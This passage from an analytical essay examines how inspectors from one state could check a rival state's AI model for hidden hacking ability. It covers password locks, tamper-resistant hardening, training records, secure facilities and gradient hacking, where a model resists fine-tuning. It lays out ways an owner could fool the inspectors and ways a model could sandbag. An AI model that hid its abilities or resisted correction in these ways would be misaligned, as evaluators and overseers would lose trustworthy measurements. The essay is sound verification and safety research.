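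The draft also argues that exact repetition is possible if the owner records a few details, including the type of chip, the software versions, how the owner divided the model among chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Its author has shown this for a model with 4 billion weights answering prompts, but not for training. If training could be repeated exactly, a small lock could no longer go undetected within the tolerance. Monitoring training also requires capturing the traffic between chips, which is far heavier than the traffic in and out of a group of chips that only answers prompts.

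### Connecting the inspected model to the one in use

Even a flawless record covers only the model that state A submitted. Secure hardware is meant to link that model to the one in use by comparing their fingerprints. Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which chips sign certificates that identify the model, data and code used to produce each result. They doubt that current chips are secure enough, given that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for this kind of protection. State A would also have unlimited physical access to the chips.

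The inspectors can test the deployed system instead, and keep testing it after the inspection. Sending it test questions isn't enough, because state A might recognize them and route them to the submitted model. To avoid this, the working draft proposes recording hashes of everything that passes through a data center's network connections. The inspectors later pick some of that traffic at random, and a secure facility re-runs those requests on the declared weights. If the results don't match the original answers, another model may have produced those answers. This check only involves answering prompts, which is the most developed kind of re-running.

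A password-locked model would pass both this test and a comparison of fingerprints. The password would be somewhere in the recorded traffic, and software in the secure facility could search for strange phrases in requests that drew unusually skilled responses. But a trigger as ordinary as the two-space indentation that unlocked Oak wouldn't stand out. If state A used its password in one request out of a million, the inspectors would also have to sample about 3 million requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

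Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent layers of verification, so that if a cheater gets past one, another may still catch them. They designed the layers for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. The last column of the table applies them to a much smaller target.

| Layer | How it works | Chance of exposing a lock or a hidden open copy |
|---|---|---|
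| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the models, data and code they run | Possible, if state A can't tamper with the chips |
| Network taps | Devices record traffic between chips for comparison with the declared work | Possible, if the taps cover every connection |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare total chip use with the declared work and re-run samples of it | Poor; a small job fits within the margin of error |
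| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Depends on how many people know |
| National intelligence | State B uses its own spies and intercepts | Hard to predict, but doesn't need state A's cooperation |

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Much depends on how many people know the secret. OpenAI credited 287 of its people with contributing to GPT-4. If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is 94% for 287 people and 5% for five. Real chances are not independent, since a state can choose loyal staff and watch them. Even so, the comparison suggests that Scher and Thiergart's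 optimism is better justified for a substitute, where a whole team trained and runs the real model, than for a lock that a handful of engineers could add in an afternoon.

A good program would offer more than a telephone number. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see some of their employer's claims to inspectors, so that they can recognize a false one, and arranging regular in-person meetings, so that the state can't easily keep staff away. Intelligence agencies could follow up any suspicion. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspections.

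### What the owner has reason to keep secret

Even an honest state A may have good reasons to resist these demands. An early checkpoint has few safeguards, and a rival that also had the data and code would have most of what it needs to copy the model and the methods behind it. The training data might contain military secrets or private information. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of cheating unless state A had already agreed to provide the records. Baker and colleagues point out that such an agreement can treat a refusal as a violation in itself.

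Hashes solve part of the problem, because state A reveals nothing until the inspectors choose a segment, and then it reveals only the files for that segment. Shavit proposes examining those files on a trusted cluster, a group of chips with no connection to the outside world. In Baker and colleagues' version, state B supplies and secures the chips, while state A controls what leaves the building and watches the people who work there. The facility might release only a pass or fail for each segment. Scher and Thiergart say it would be hard to create computing infrastructure that both sides trust.

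The working draft would put the facility inside the owner's data center, so that the files never leave. It would contain three separate clusters, one trusted by each of the two states and one trusted by a third party, and would release a result only if all three agreed. A dishonest cluster could still leak a little information by producing errors on purpose, since each blocked result conveys one bit. The two states would have to agree on how many errors to tolerate.

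Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for a shared facility, because state A could use them to show that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights or data. These proofs are still very slow. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one system needed 803 seconds on a single chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens once. A proof of training would also have to cover the gradient calculations and trillions of tokens.

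Inspectors can check records with only a pass or fail result, but to fine-tune the earlier checkpoint they have to read the model's attempts, work out why they failed and change their methods. State A would have to let them work with its least protected weights for weeks. It might accept that in a guarded building where its own staff search everyone who leaves, but it would still be taking a real risk, and state B would have to accept the same risk when its own models were inspected.

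## Whether the weakness of these defenses favors the inspector

Fine-tuning quickly defeats most published defenses, which is a problem for a company that wants to release a model openly. In an inspection, the inspectors do the fine-tuning, so the same results seem to work in their favor. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025) argues that safety researchers should prioritize resistance to tampering. It also argues that tampering brings out harmful capabilities better than prompting does, which helps evaluators.

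The weakness of the defenses matters only when fine-tuning fails to bring out the skill. If the inspectors get the submitted copy to hack, they know it can, however well hardening usually works. If they don't, they can reason that hardening rarely withstands fine-tuning, so their training would probably have uncovered a hidden skill, and the copy probably has none.

How much this reasoning is worth depends on *r*, the chance that a copy with a hidden skill withstands everything the inspectors try. Suppose state B starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the copy hides the skill, and that a copy without the skill never passes the test. After a failed attempt, the chance that the copy hides the skill is

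0.2*r* / (0.2*r* + 0.8)

This is about 1% if *r* is 5%, 11% if *r* is 50%, and 18% if *r* is 90%. The published failures favor state B only if they show that *r* is small for a copy state A has prepared.

### A model that resists training by itself

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a careful version of the argument about a different opponent, the model itself. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning.) Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute apparently co-wrote it. The model may gradient hack, which means choosing its outputs so that training changes its weights to suit its own aims.

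Evan Hubinger introduced the idea in *Gradient hacking*, a 2019 post. In one version, a model checks whether its aims have changed and fails badly if they have. Any small change to those aims would then worsen its performance, so training would not change them.

The 2026 post describes a hypothetical developer that will deploy a model only if it lacks some dangerous ability. The developer fine-tunes the model on questions with correct answers, then tests it on other questions from the same source. A model that has the ability can't get deployed just by answering badly, because the fine-tuning would correct that. Its weights must still produce bad answers after fine-tuning, and the model has to bring about such weights through its own behavior.

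Nobody has evidence of a model doing this, so the post looks at researchers who tried to produce such weights on purpose. Its argument has three premises:

- TAR's designers optimized the weights directly for resistance, with full control of the data and the training algorithm, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo the result. Either no weights resist fine-tuning, or TAR can't find them.
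- A developer can do everything a model can do from inside, and more. The model can affect only its internal activity and its outputs, whereas the developer can also change how the training works.
- The model is about as capable as a human and not hugely more intelligent than the researchers.

If the researchers couldn't find such weights, the model should have even more trouble finding them. Conjecture's *gradient hacking is extremely difficult* had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 for a different reason. It argued that gradient descent is so powerful and flexible that a part of the network working against it would probably not survive supervised training.

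The post lists several caveats. A model might develop its own aims early in training, whereas developers usually apply tamper resistance after pretraining. Models trained on filtered data resist fine-tuning for much longer, but filtering data doesn't seem a plausible way to produce a model with aims of its own. Tamper-resistance methods will probably improve too. The argument covers only supervised fine-tuning, not the many other kinds of training that developers use.

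One commenter replied that reinforcement learning is different because a model can influence what it learns from, and might use this to plant a backdoor that supervised training could not remove without the trigger. Another commenter doubted that anyone had established this, and had little success the one time they tried to get a model to do it. Jang and colleagues' locked models did resist reinforcement learning, but training on demonstrations quickly restored their abilities, which fits the post's narrower claim.

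### From the model to its owner

The post argues that if a developer can't find weights that resist fine-tuning, a model acting from inside can't either, because it has less control than the developer. That second premise doesn't help state B against state A, which is a developer with all the control that TAR's designers had and far more money.

Only the first premise applies here, and it is evidence about the methods researchers have tried so far. Those methods will probably improve. This caveat is minor in the original argument but central here, because state A may already have improved them.

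State B does get some reassurance about a smaller risk, that the model will defeat supervised fine-tuning without state A's help. The inspectors needn't worry much about this if the model is roughly human-level.

### Advantages for the inspectors

Like anyone who downloads an open model, the inspectors can train the copy of the weights, edit it, add noise to it and start again from the original after a failure. But the people who attack open models have no deadline and can build on one another's work. TAR, for example, looked strong in 2024, and its weaknesses became clear only after another team reran the attacks with the original code. State B has one team, limited time and no paper explaining what state A did, though its practice models can partly make up for this.

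Inspectors can choose their training data freely because no company's moderation system limits it. They still need good enough examples, which they may lack if state A is ahead in hacking. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats ordinary failures like this one as a greater concern than gradient hacking. A model may also do worse when it imitates people than when it works in its own way. On one research benchmark, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. If the model sometimes succeeds at the task, reinforcement learning is the best remedy because it lets the model find its own approach.

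Inspectors don't need to preserve the model's other abilities as a criminal would, because they only want to know whether the skill was there. This advantage is limited because hacking depends on some of those other abilities. Inspectors can ruin the model's poetry, but if they ruin its programming or its ability to follow a plan, it will fail at hacking whether or not state A hid anything. They therefore have to keep measuring programming and planning.

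**Inspectors can provably undo some kinds of hardening.** Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker willing to enlarge the model can reverse any slowdown that comes from inflated singular values. They also found that earlier defenses were easy to undo with training algorithms that adapt to curvature. The theorems don't cover TAR or SEAM, so for those state B can rely only on the record of past failures of such defenses.

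A more recent result gives inspectors another tool but also creates a problem for them. A language model computes which earlier tokens to attend to by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. If someone multiplies the weights that produce the queries by *α* and divides those that produce the keys by *α*, the products and the model's answers stay the same. But under plain gradient descent, the query weights change as if their learning rate were *α*² times smaller, and the key weights as if theirs were *α*² times larger. With *α* = 8, that is a factor of 64.

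Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) applied this to O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They fine-tuned each model three times on hazardous biology questions, for 293 steps each time.

| Model | Scaling factor *α* | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
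| Unfiltered | 1 (unchanged) | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 (unchanged) | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up on the training questions, and it made the unfiltered model look as if it had never seen the material. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once scaling is considered. That goes somewhat beyond these figures, because the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind on new questions, the runs were short, and the unfiltered model in this comparison had not been sped up.

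Inspectors can use the trick to speed up a slow copy without extra training or data. However, state A can use it to slow a copy down, and unlike SpecDef, it adds no layers that would reveal its use. The trick also makes the comparison with a reference model less reliable, because how fast a model learns depends partly on a scaling unrelated to the knowledge stored in it. State B should train both models at several scalings and compare the best result for each.

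Redwood Research points out that a model that underperforms on only a few tasks leaves a conspicuous gap in its performance, while one that underperforms on many gives training more chances to correct it. An owner deciding how many abilities to lock faces the same tradeoff. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training on unrelated tasks partly unlocked Cedar, which hid many abilities, but not Oak, which hid only one. A narrow lock like Oak's is therefore the better choice for state A, and inspectors would have to compare hacking scores with programming scores to notice it.

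### Advantages for the owner

State A's hardening has to withstand only one team for the few weeks of the inspection, whereas the safeguards on an openly released model have to hold against everyone indefinitely. State B's best response is to leave a wide margin in its budget and to retest the stored copy when better methods appear. State A would then have to harden its copy against methods that nobody has invented yet. But retesting works only if the agreement lets the copy stay in the guarded facility, and discovering a violation two years later may be too late to matter.

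**The owner may know the protocol.** State A could train the copy against any method it expects, as TAR's designers did with an attack that had beaten their model. Models may also be able to tell their own writing from someone else's, so State A could produce a copy that imitates demonstrations perfectly during training but fails again when it writes for itself. Redwood Research suggests having people replace irregular stretches of the model's own attempts so it can't predict whose words come next.

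The two states can agree on the budget and the stopping rule while state B keeps its examples and some of its methods secret. But if the inspectors work in a building that state A controls, state A may learn enough from the first inspection to prepare for the second.

State A might accept a defense that reduces the model's general ability if it never intends to use the copy it submits. But if the fingerprint check is reliable, state A has to use the same damaged model that it submits. Comparing the model's ability with its training compute is a weaker safeguard, because it would catch only severe damage.

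**A state can use more compute than academic defenders.** State A could simulate the whole inspection while hardening its copy, but state B also has a state's resources, so compute alone gives neither side a decisive lead. In the example budget, simulating a full-length attack in every round of TAR would take about twice as much compute as state B's 400 runs. If state B makes its runs ten times longer, state A has to lengthen its simulated attacks to match, and it has to guess the length in advance.

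State A gains more from being able to choose. Suppose it builds 100 hardened versions, each with an independent 1% chance of surviving an inspection like state B's, and tests them all against its own imitation of that inspection. The chance that at least one really would survive is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%

The versions would not really be independent, since methods from one team tend to fail for the same reasons, and a version that survives an imitation may not survive the real thing. But state A will submit its best version, so the failure rate of published defenses is too optimistic a guide to *r*.

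Redwood Research proposes judging a team that stands in for an attacker by comparing its labor and skill with the attacker's. A hundred full-time contractors compare well with the likely number of lone terrorists, but they might not compare well with a state's best AI researchers. The team that hardens state B's practice models should therefore be about as large and skilled as the team state A could assign to hardening.

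**The owner can submit a substitute model that never learned to hack.** If state A does this, the weakness of hardening methods doesn't help state B, because the finding that the copy can't hack is true. Only training records and a search for undeclared training can help state B in this case.

The table sets the two positions side by side.

| | State A | State B | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
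| Time | Hardening must last until the tests end | Has weeks, or longer if it can retest the copy | Repeat tests on the stored copy |
| Knowledge | Knows how it hardened the copy and may learn the protocol | Chooses its methods after the weights are fixed | Secret methods; practice models |
| Compute | Can simulate long attacks | Can run long attacks | Practice models hardened at similar expense |
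| Damage | Can accept it in a copy it doesn't use | Can accept it only in abilities that hacking doesn't need | Fingerprints; expected ability for the training compute |
| Hacking expertise | May be ahead | May lack good demonstrations | Reinforcement learning |
| Other models | May keep a better one | Sees only what state A submits | Training records; search for undeclared training |

### When the argument holds and what would reverse it

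State B can treat a failure to bring out the skill as good evidence that the copy lacks it if four conditions hold:

- The inspectors' examples or scoring are good enough to bring out the skill in practice models that are known to have it.
- State A's hardening is not much better than the best that state B has built and opened.
- State A did not train the copy against the particular methods the inspectors used.
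- The training left the copy's programming and general ability intact.

State B can check the first and last directly. It can only estimate the second, and it has to protect its own secrets to have much confidence in the third. Even when all four hold, the conclusion applies to the submitted copy and not to any other model that state A may have.

A single defense could overturn the argument if it survived independent tests in which the testers chose their own data and settings, searched widely, and trained for as long as a state could. The protected model would also have to keep its general ability, and a password or something similar would have to restore the hidden skill, since otherwise the method only makes the model hard to teach. None of the defenses described so far has met that standard.

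In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report the most promising recent result. They trained models from scratch on web text after removing the fifth of it with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make each model match an unfiltered one. At 1 billion weights, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with the suppression steps. The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times in the smallest model, with 113 million weights, to 20 times in the largest.

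Two million tokens is still less than 1% of one run in the example budget, so whether a run is long enough for a larger model depends on how that number grows. If it kept rising with model size as it did across these four models, a model with 100 billion weights would need roughly 70 million tokens, well within a 300-million-token run. But the number for the largest of the four was also about 0.01% of its pretraining text, and the same share of the example model's 20 trillion tokens would be 2 billion, several times the length of the run. Both projections extrapolate very far from results on small models.

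Glarou and Jaggi's method suppresses knowledge instead of hiding it, so state A would need a second model for its own use. A lock built in during pretraining would be a more serious threat to the argument. The locks in Greenblatt and colleagues' toy experiment were far too weak to stop state B. Nobody has published a test of such a lock in a large model, and a state with a working one would have strong reason to keep it secret.
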